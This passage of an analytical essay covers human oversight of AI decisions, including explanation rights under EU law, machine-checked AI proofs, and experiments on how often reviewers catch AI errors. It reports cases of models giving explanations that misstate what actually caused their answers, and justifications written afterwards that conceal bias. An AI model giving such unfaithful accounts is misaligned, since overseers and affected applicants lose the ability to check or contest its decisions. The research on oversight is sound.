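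The employee can test the stated reasons. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes changing the factors that the written reasoning called decisive and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. As in the entry test for step 3, he can run the model without the missed payment, and a second "refuse" would show that the payment was not decisive. This catches false grounds one case at a time, but if two grounds were each enough for a refusal and the text mentions only one, he will know that something is missing but not what it is.

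*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares two other tests, which work on the reasoning itself. One edits the written steps, the other makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, and both then check whether the answer changes. The thesis trained models to do better on one measure, tested them on the other, and found the two related but asymmetric. A good score on one test therefore does not establish that a model's reasoning is faithful in general.

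Different failures also need different tools to detect. According to Barez and colleagues, a careful reader can find steps that contradict each other, and a tester who can alter the prompt can expose a bias. A hidden shortcut behind a coherent text shows up only in an analysis of the model's internals. Few loan officers will ever have the tools for that analysis, so an employee with the full written reasoning stays at step 0 for some kinds of error.

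### The demand for reconstruction in EU law

European law gives people a right to something close to the causes of a decision. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which did not fit the decision to refuse her.

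She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them rests solely on automated processing. The Court held that this amounts to a genuine right to an explanation, reasoning that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it.

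The judgment requires the agency to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which seems to rule out a justification written afterwards with no connection to what the system did. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. Material for repeating the computation would therefore not satisfy the law by itself. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

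She might not be able to check the explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. He also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the other information. The Court of Justice did not require such a list. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit the information to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. Austria could not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In such a case, a judge with an expert, rather than the applicant, may be the one able to verify the explanation.

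Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. The current text, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. A person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR provision, the article does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a credit refusal could still be covered if an employee confirmed it. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

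"Main elements" is vague. A bank might argue that the woman's rent and income are the main elements of its decision, even if they had no influence on the model. BEUC argues that the Court's reading of the GDPR should also govern Article 86, and that an explanation must enable consumers to recognise a violation and complain about it. That would favour explaining what caused a decision over justifying it. But BEUC is an advocacy group, and it is asking for official guidelines because the text leaves room for doubt.

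It is also unclear when people can start using the right. The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed the rules in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, but those sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For credit scoring and other uses on the same list, FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that its system does not yet legally count as high-risk, and an applicant could respond that her right to an explanation was not postponed.

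### Whether a justification is enough

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to demand the causes of a decision. In their view, the woman needs to understand why the refusal is right, if it is right, and how a computer arrived at it is irrelevant. They argue, with good reason, that a model seldom uses the things that make a decision correct and instead uses proxies, which are facts that tend to accompany those things. If the employee learns that a change of address raised the estimate, he knows which proxy the model used, but not what it stood for or whether the bank should care about it.

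They illustrate this with a man who has late-stage cancer. His doctor leans towards chemotherapy, but an AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group. If he learned only what caused the recommendation, he might reject it as prejudiced. Yet chemotherapy would probably take away his enjoyment of food, and he sees little point in living if he cannot share the meals of his community. A justification would mention this, and the doctor would learn what she had overlooked.

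The same philosophers point out that people judge a loan officer by whether his stated reasons are good, whether he applies them consistently and whether his decisions fit them, not by trying to read his mind. If a banker acts on reasons that pass those tests, the philosophers consider her procedure fair, regardless of what happened inside the software that prompted her. They also expect justifications to expose mistakes, since an argument for a wrong decision probably contains a factual error or a bad inference that an expert could catch.

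An example from Barez and colleagues shows where this view is convincing. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 36 + 59. Its internal activity combined ordinary addition with something like a remembered table of approximate sums, but when asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That description was wrong about what caused the answer, but it fully justified the answer, because anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the sum is 95. This is enough for a person who only wants the sum, but a person who wants to know whether the model will get the next sum right learns very little from it.

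A wrong sum can be traced to a faulty step, such as forgetting to carry the one, but a loan refusal can have a plausible justification even if the applicant would have repaid. The philosophers accept that people may fall for a misleading justification, but reply that people are even worse at noticing gaps in their own reasoning. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations improve reviewers' decisions in practice, however good the justifications are in principle.

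The more serious reply is that a justification written afterwards may hide the real cause. Suppose a bank's model is biased against black applicants. It refuses a black man with a credit score of 680, and a second program writes that the bank requires 720. White applicants in similar circumstances are refused only if they score below 660, and their refusal letters cite that limit. Either limit would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so an employee who reads one letter at a time will find nothing wrong.

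Defenders of justification discuss this example themselves. They propose auditing the justifications regularly for consistency, and add that looking inside the model would not remove the need for such audits. An audit would expose this bank because its letters contradict each other. A subtler program could avoid the contradiction by citing a short credit history in one letter, high rent in the next and a new job in a third. All three reasons might be true. To uncover the bias, the auditor would have to search the approved loans for white applicants with equally short histories or equally high rents, and few pairs of applicants match closely enough to prove much. If she can run the model, she can more quickly test for bias by changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the estimate changes, although she may still miss a stand-in such as a postcode.

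Justification also does nothing about the fault in the payment system. If the letter cites the woman's rent, she may accept the refusal as fair and never learn that the bank recorded her on-time payment as missed.

The bank could give her both kinds of reason. It could tell her that the move and the new job took the model's estimate over the limit, and separately that it considers the refusal right because the instalments and her rent would take too much of her income. She could then dispute the facts, the weight the model gave them or the lending policy. If the causes and the justifications differ across many files, the bank should examine the model, because its staff are defending refusals with reasons that the model does not use.

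## Whether the three kinds of check form a single ordered scale

Numbering the checks from 1 to 3 suggests that they build on one another. The working scale is a true scale only if anyone who can reconstruct the reasoning behind a decision can also check the process, and anyone who can check the process can also check the outcome. Survey researchers call a scale with this property a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman. School arithmetic is close to a Guttman scale, since nearly everyone who can do long division can also subtract.

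A reviewer either has or lacks each of the three abilities, so eight combinations are possible. A single ordered scale allows only four of them: no ability, the outcome check alone, the outcome and process checks, or all three. A reviewer with any other combination cannot be placed on the scale.

### Four reviewers

| Reviewer | Outcome check | Process check | Reconstruction | Independent re-decision |
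|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematician with an AI-written proof and a proof checker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A doctor who rereads a scan without knowing how the model works | No | No | No | Yes |
| A parole board with a points-based score, for a prisoner it does not release | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bank employee with the full logs of a loan refusal | No | Yes | No | No |

The bank employee is an exception to the rule, because he can reach step 2 for this refusal but not step 1. He gets a "no" for re-decision because he has no training in lending and sees the model's figure of 11 percent before he opens the file.

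The parole board is a clearer counterexample to a single scale, because it has the ability at the top but lacks the one at the bottom. Suppose the score gives points for age, earlier convictions and conduct in prison. The board can add up the points on paper, compare each fact with the court records and see which one put the prisoner over the limit. But it cannot learn whether he would have committed another crime if it had released him, which is the problem of selective labels again.

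A person can also be able to reconstruct a decision without being able to check the process behind it. A bank could give applicants a web page where they change one fact at a time and see the new estimate. An applicant could learn from it that her move decided the case without knowing whether the bank had withdrawn that version of the model in March.

The doctor poses a different problem. On the day of the scan she has no biopsy result, no logs and no account of the model's grounds, so the scale wrongly puts her at step 0, "no check possible". Suppose she is right about 90 percent of scans, the model is right about 95 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both give yes-or-no answers, she will disagree with the model in 90 percent of the cases where it is wrong and in only 10 percent of those where it is right, so she has plenty of verification capacity as defined.

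When the doctor and the model disagree, though, the doctor is usually wrong. Only the model is wrong in 4.5 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.05), and only the doctor is wrong in 9.5 percent (0.1 × 0.95), so she is right in about a third of their disagreements. Re-decision is therefore a good way to choose which patients need a biopsy, but not to overrule the model. It needs its own grade alongside the scale, because the doctor can re-decide without being able to do any of the three checks, while the mathematician can do two of them but can't re-decide.

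### Easy to check and hard to find

The mathematician fits the scale at step 2, but her case raises doubts about what a step number means. AI-written results from 2026 are good examples.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the formulas, shows whether the map can be undone near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another set of polynomial formulas undoes the whole map. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables, found with the AI model Claude Fable.

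The mathematician Terence Tao wrote out the check in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different inputs give the same output, so nobody can work back from the output to the input. The third formula is

2z<sub>1</sub> − 3z<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>z<sub>2</sub> − z<sub>1</sub><sup>3</sup>z<sub>3</sub>.

It gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the input (1, −3/2, 13/2) and also gives 0 for (0, 0, −1/4). The other two formulas take a minute longer to check and also agree.

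Finding such a map is harder. The determinant is constant only if roughly 1,300 coefficients are zero, while three general polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients in total to adjust. Tao considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found the example.

Mathematicians also checked the counterexample before they understood it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it with the proof assistant Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Mathematicians later explained that three inputs share an output because a product of three different linear factors can be split into one factor and a pair in three ways. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step and confirms it by calculation. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and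 Nguyen) could account for which products of variables appear in the formulas but not for their coefficients.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A counterexample is a single object that anyone can test, but a claim of impossibility covers infinitely many cases. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of such a claim, VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the 1970s. The claim concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant of a large table, but the proofs establish that there is no comparably quick way to calculate the permanent using additions and multiplications. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent of an n ×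 n table requires at least 2<sup>Ω((log n)<sup>4/3</sup>)</sup> operations, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. This number eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

Nobody can confirm this by trying out calculations one at a time, so both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which statements and proofs are precise enough for a small program, the kernel, to check whether every step follows. Anthropic's version has about 73,000 lines and OpenAI's about 440,000, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers, consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note.

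A Lean proof can contain "sorry" in place of a missing step, or rely on an unproved assumption added as an axiom. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a grading scheme for Lean proofs, counts a proof as complete only if it uses just Lean's standard axioms and neither it nor anything it depends on contains "sorry". Software can check both conditions, and if they hold, the formal statement is true unless Lean itself has a bug.

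Someone must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. In a mountain range, this means that some point is at least as high as every other point. One plausible-looking formal version reverses the order of "some" and "every", so that for every point there is some point at least as high. This is trivially true because every point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a very short proof of this version, and a hasty reader might believe that it proved the real theorem.

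A similar mistake is easy to imagine for VP ≠ VNP. The calculations it concerns can reuse intermediate results as often as needed. If the Lean definition had forbidden reuse, the kernel could have accepted a correct proof of a weaker theorem.

Checking the statement takes much less reading than checking the proof. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that a person needs to read the final statement and the definitions it uses but can ignore the intermediate results in a complete proof. An intermediate result cannot make the final statement false, however odd it looks. Where a trusted formal statement already exists, software can compare the new statement with it. When Anthropic used AI agents to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the agents' statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

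A new theorem may have no such statement to match, and AI judges are not yet a good substitute for a human reader. In one test that Mickus and Petkevičius cite, 17.9 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's approvals were false positives on weakened statements. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistake, but it recognised only 52.4 percent of the items that had a proper formal version. Mickus and Petkevičius also audited ten linked projects on faster ways to multiply whole numbers. Five carried the label "Proved", but only three of those established the full claim, and the other two covered fixed special cases.

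A paper that accompanies a correct Lean proof can still be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a written argument that x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. Their argument used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup>. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors, (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1), so the proof did not support the argument they had written. They also found mismatches in real research. In OpenAI's paper on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, one estimate assumes control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five.

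The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson dismisses this kind of complaint. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he argues that the Lean versions certify the VP ≠ VNP proofs well beyond what journals normally demand, and he expects people to seize on slight deviations from the written text to declare the proofs false. He is right about the theorems, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows a theorem to be correct. Their objection matters to someone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true. The written proof may differ from the one Lean checked, just as a plausible explanation given to a loan officer may not match what the model computed.

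### Verified but not understood

In *Limits of Truth* (2026), Mark Pesce separates verification from what he calls discernment. Verification establishes that a result meets its stated demand, while discernment means understanding the result and judging whether it was worth wanting. By this division, the kernel verifies the proof of VP ≠ VNP, and a person needs discernment to decide whether the formal statement is the intended one.

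Even people who check every step of a proof themselves can fail to understand it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a difficult manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When his advisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He did not really understand the result until years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

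Pesce argues that verification works however far the author's ability exceeds the reader's, but that discernment does not work across such a gap. The Jacobian example suggests that this is too pessimistic about discernment, since Tao published his explanation the day after the announcement. Pesce allows that teams and tools can extend what people understand, but it is much less clear whether they can extend it to 17 million lines.

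The mathematician's "no" for reconstruction reflects this gap. She gets "yes" for the other two kinds of check, even though the kernel follows steps and so seems to make only a process check, because in mathematics, unlike in lending, valid steps are enough to establish that the result is right.

She can therefore be almost certain that the theorem is true, while the parole board cannot know whether it was right to deny parole. Yet she is at step 2, and the board is at step 3 if we ignore its missing outcome check. Yin's Verification Autonomy Levels would probably reverse this order, because they grade the source of the standard.

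### Three ways to repair the scale

There are three ways to repair the scale. The first keeps the numbers but uses them only to rank the checks by how hard they are for the reviewer, so a higher number does not necessarily mean that the decision is more likely to be right. The second replaces the number with a profile that grades each ability separately. The third lists the abilities that a particular use requires and takes the lowest grade among them as the overall grade. The table applies all three to the proof and the parole score.

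| Method | Machine-checked proof | Parole score | Higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of demand | Step 2 | Step 3 | Parole score |
| Profile | Outcome yes, process yes, reconstruction no | Outcome no, process yes, reconstruction yes | Neither |
| Weakest ability, if the use requires outcome and process checks | Pass | Fail | Proof |
| Weakest ability, if the use requires process checks and reconstruction | Fail | Pass | Parole score |

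A manufacturer could submit the same kind of proof for the software in an insulin pump, and a regulator would then have to decide how much the lack of an explanation matters.

Ranking the checks by how demanding they are gives a regulator a single number that is easy to put in a rule and useful for planning. At step 3, for example, reviewers need access to the model and training in how to test it. The ranking is only rough, since anyone can reconstruct a paper scorecard in minutes, while a process check of a year's logs may take weeks. The greater danger is that people will read the number as a safety rating. A supplier could advertise the parole score as "step 3", and few buyers would realize that nobody knows how often it keeps harmless people in prison.

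A profile shows that omission and what to fix first. The parole authority needs evidence about outcomes, and the bank needs to give its employee the grounds for refusals. A profile can also record re-decision, so the doctor gets credit for what she can do. But it gives the regulator no easy ranking and no pass mark. Companies can also quote their best grade and leave out the rest, as some of the multiplication projects could do with the word "Proved".

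Grading by the weakest required ability prevents that, because excellent records cannot make up for missing grounds. Konrad and colleagues likewise take the lowest of their six scores. But the grade discards information. A bank that fails on reconstruction can double the number of mistyped incomes it catches without improving its grade. The grade also depends on which abilities are required, as the last two rows of the table show, and choosing them is a matter of judgement. A regulator who required an outcome check for every individual loan refusal would permanently fail every bank, however well it treated its applicants.

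The most practical answer is to combine a profile with a minimum for each use. Mickus and Petkevičius do something close to this. They give each claim a technical grade for the proof and a credited grade, which cannot exceed the technical grade or a cap set by an audit of the statement. A complete proof of a weakened statement can get a technical grade of 3 and a credited grade of 0, so an auditor can see that the claim failed and that the fault is in the statement.

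A regulator could combine the bank's profile with a minimum in the same way. If the rule for credit required process checks and reconstruction, the bank would fail only because its employee lacks the grounds for the refusal, which the bank can give him.

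## What human reviewers detect, and how their capacity is measured and lost

The bank's profile improves if it gives its employee the grounds for each refusal, but only tests on people can show whether he then catches more wrong refusals. Researchers have run many such tests, mostly on students, online workers and programmers, and a few on professionals. Reviewers usually missed a large share of the errors, and showing them more of the system's reasoning did not reliably help.

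### Confident reviewers and silent errors

Programming is a favourable case for reviewers, because they can read everything the system produced. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six short tasks each to do with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the error was silent, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, reopen the requirements and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

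Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a result, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had found the error, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found it. Time was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the error, so the difference does not prove that slower reviewers catch more errors.

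Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of delegating work to AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates varied even more by error, from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. The average of 39 percent therefore applies to this set of errors and is weak evidence about programmers in general.

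A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the effect is real, one uneventful case is enough for the extra care to wear off. Most of the cases a loan officer reviews are uneventful.

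### Planted errors and d′

Dissanayake and colleagues could count the missed errors only because they had planted them. In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors a reviewer has missed. An organisation can estimate the share that reviewers miss by planting, or "seeding", errors, as in the entry tests for the working scale. Gan and Gan add that the reviewers should not have seen the cases before, and that independent experts should decide the right answers.

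Reviewers differ in how readily they flag a case, which makes their detection rates hard to compare. Signal detection theory deals with this by combining the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into one number:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(91%) is about 1.35 and z(5%) is −1.645. In the theory, every case arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong decisions arouse more on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap, and d′ is the distance between their averages. The reviewer separately chooses how much suspicion is enough to flag a case. If she becomes stricter, she flags more wrong decisions and more right ones, while her d′ stays the same.

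If a reviewer wrongly flags 5 percent of correct decisions, a d′ of 1.645 means that the reviewer detects 50 percent of the wrong decisions. The d′ is the z-score of the detection rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate, which here is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. At the same false-alarm rate, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.993 detects about 91 percent of the wrong decisions. Someone who flags cases at random flags correct and wrong decisions at the same rate and has a d′ of 0.

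A reviewer can have a very high detection rate but a mediocre d′. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models acted as the overseers, gives the example of 99 percent detection with 58 percent false alarms. The resulting d′ is 2.12, well below that of a reviewer who detects 91 percent with 5 percent false alarms. The study also records whether an overseer who rejects a wrong decision names the requirement it violated, since a generally suspicious overseer will reject some errors by accident. The bank could likewise record whether an employee who flags a refusal has found the mistyped income or is objecting to something else, such as the tone of the letter.

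*EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos, and its human experts did worse than either of these examples. They flagged 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings, for a d′ of about 1.13. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were off by two points and 55 percent of those off by four.

Small tests provide only rough estimates of how well reviewers detect errors. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 wrong and 100 right cases estimate a d′ of 1.645 with a standard error of about 0.25. At 5 percent false alarms, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 69 percent. With 400 right cases instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.16. A bank that plants five errors a month will need to pool results from many employees, or wait a long time, to learn much about anyone's ability to detect errors.

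A planted error also needs an undisputed right answer, which errors of fairness often lack. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that reviewers under the EU's AI Act have to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and ask whether a company's reviewer would be bound by the supplier's interpretation of fairness. The bank can still plant a blatant case, such as two identical applications with different surnames and different results, but its figures on how well reviewers catch typing errors will be more convincing than its figures on how well they catch unfairness.

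### Override rates

It would be much cheaper to count how often reviewers override the system, since the organisation's records already contain that number. But the override rate mixes the reviewer's ability with the quality of the system. If a share e of the decisions is wrong and the reviewer overrides every decision he flags, then

override rate = e × detection rate + (1 − e) × false-alarm rate.

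An override rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer detects errors. The reviewer in the earlier example, who flagged 1,140 of 10,000 decisions, would override 11.4 percent of them, but so would a colleague who picked 11.4 percent of the files at random. A third employee who overrides nothing may not be checking the decisions, or the system may have made few or no errors that month.

Frequent overriding can do harm, so an auditor who takes overrides as a sign of vigilance can rate poor reviewers highly. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people had to tell truthful statements from deceptive ones with advice from a model that was right 90 percent of the time. Their final answers were right 76 percent of the time. In every 100 judgements, they must have reversed at least 14 that were correct, or 24 if they also corrected all ten of the model's mistakes.

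The changes reviewers make can also be a poor measure of what they notice. In *EduPanel*, experts could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They revised 17 percent where the AI was right and 21 percent where it had a planted error, a far smaller difference than the one between their flagging rates in the two cases. Where managers discourage overrides, as some did in Poland's employment service, a low override rate may only mean that staff have learned not to voice their disagreement.

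### Whether reasons improve detection

Access to a system's reasons improved detection in some experiments, mainly where checking the reasons was quicker than working out the case. In many others, it led people to accept more of the system's answers, including wrong ones. There is less evidence on access to the process. Everyone in the programming study could read the code, so a lack of access does not explain the errors they missed, but without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how much access helped.

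Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but would struggle to find the answer themselves. They asked high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different version of the display. The table gives the detection and false-alarm rates, and d′ calculated from them.

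| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers detected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 |
| An argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 |

People who read the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers but detected no more of the wrong ones. An argument for the answer made detection slightly worse. Arguments on both sides gave the highest detection rate, and Palod and colleagues conclude that only this version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The d′ values do not support this conclusion, because d′ was at least as high for the full reasoning. It seems safer to say that the two-sided version made people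 more willing to reject an answer than the full reasoning did, which is useful if a missed error is worse than a false alarm. Even that is tentative, because with about 100 right and 100 wrong answers for each version, the standard error of each d′ is nearly 0.2, and chance could account for even the largest gap in the table.

Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83 percent of cases, and the full reasoning least often, in 56.5 percent. A bank that chose explanations by asking staff which they liked might therefore pick the version with the lowest detection rate.

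Other recent experiments are also discouraging. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's accuracy after they saw an AI's prediction and again after they saw the explanation. When the prediction was wrong, 33.67 percent of their answers were right both times. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people given explanations relied on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. One likely cause is that people stop looking for errors once they agree with the AI. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's written reasoning and found that participants who agreed with its conclusion were less likely to notice them. An employee who already thinks an applicant looks risky may therefore be the wrong person to check the reasons for refusing her.

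The same thing happened with older systems. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

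The main exception is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022), which reports five studies in which 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. They rest on the idea that people weigh the effort of checking a machine's answer against what they stand to gain by it, rather than deferring out of blind trust. The studies varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay, and all three affected how often people accepted wrong answers. Explanations reduced this when they made checking the answer easy compared with solving the maze, which fits Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer.

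For the bank, this suggests that how a reason is stated matters as much as whether it is true. An employee can check "Missed payment on 3 March" in a minute if it comes with a link to the payment record. "Change of address: 3 percentage points" may be just as accurate, but he can do very little to check it unless he can run the model.

Another approach is to make people think before they can agree with the AI. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested "cognitive forcing functions", such as requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. These reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did. But people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it, so a bank that introduced such a step would probably get complaints from the employees who most needed it. People who enjoy demanding mental work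 also benefited more than others.

Giving people evidence to weigh, instead of a recommendation with reasons, has similar drawbacks. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this "evaluative" design on people reporting illegal content online. Wrong advice from the AI reduced their accuracy less than it did with conventional explanations. However, people were faster with conventional explanations when the AI was right, and the evaluative design did not reduce excessive removals when the AI's advice was too broad.

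### Professionals and a discriminatory system

Few experiments use people who make such decisions for a living. The largest one here comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Germany and Italy. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did well.

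About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which kind they had, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so people could clearly see when a man gained marks for his gender.

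The professionals followed the fair and generic AI systems equally. Those who decided alone had somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, while with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women, and Italian applicants were also disadvantaged. Checking outcomes would not have helped, because the generic lending model was more accurate than the fair one, at 91.7 percent against 84.5 percent, though the researchers did not test either on fresh data.

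These people also often went against the AI. They chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55 percent of the time, even when the grades were two points apart, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Some of their overrides favored the kind of applicant they preferred, so a bank with staff like these would have a high override rate and still make discriminatory decisions.

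The participants may have noticed the discrimination but not considered it their job to remove it. In interviews with 13 of the participants, people described their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests before their own view of what was fair. Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override. The Commission's summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends such guidelines and showing decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The stakes in the experiment were a few euros, so people might behave better when their decision affects a real applicant, or worse when they answer to a real manager.

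### What the combined results say

Single experiments can mislead, so it helps to compare them with two large reviews. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

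These figures closely resemble those for older systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

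One experiment in the earlier review illustrates this, using the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. The review suggests that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. This is awkward for human oversight because organisations have most reason to automate the tasks where the system outperforms their staff, and in those tasks a reviewer is most likely to lower the accuracy.

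The two analyses disagree about explanations. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 one, although the researchers call this later result exploratory. It need not contradict the experiments on detection, because if an AI is usually right, an explanation that merely persuades people to accept the AI's answers will improve their average score and still leave them worse at catching its mistakes. Neither analysis gives a detection rate, since both measure the quality of final answers. The newer one also depends on AI agents having read the papers correctly, which the researchers checked on only 30 papers at each stage.

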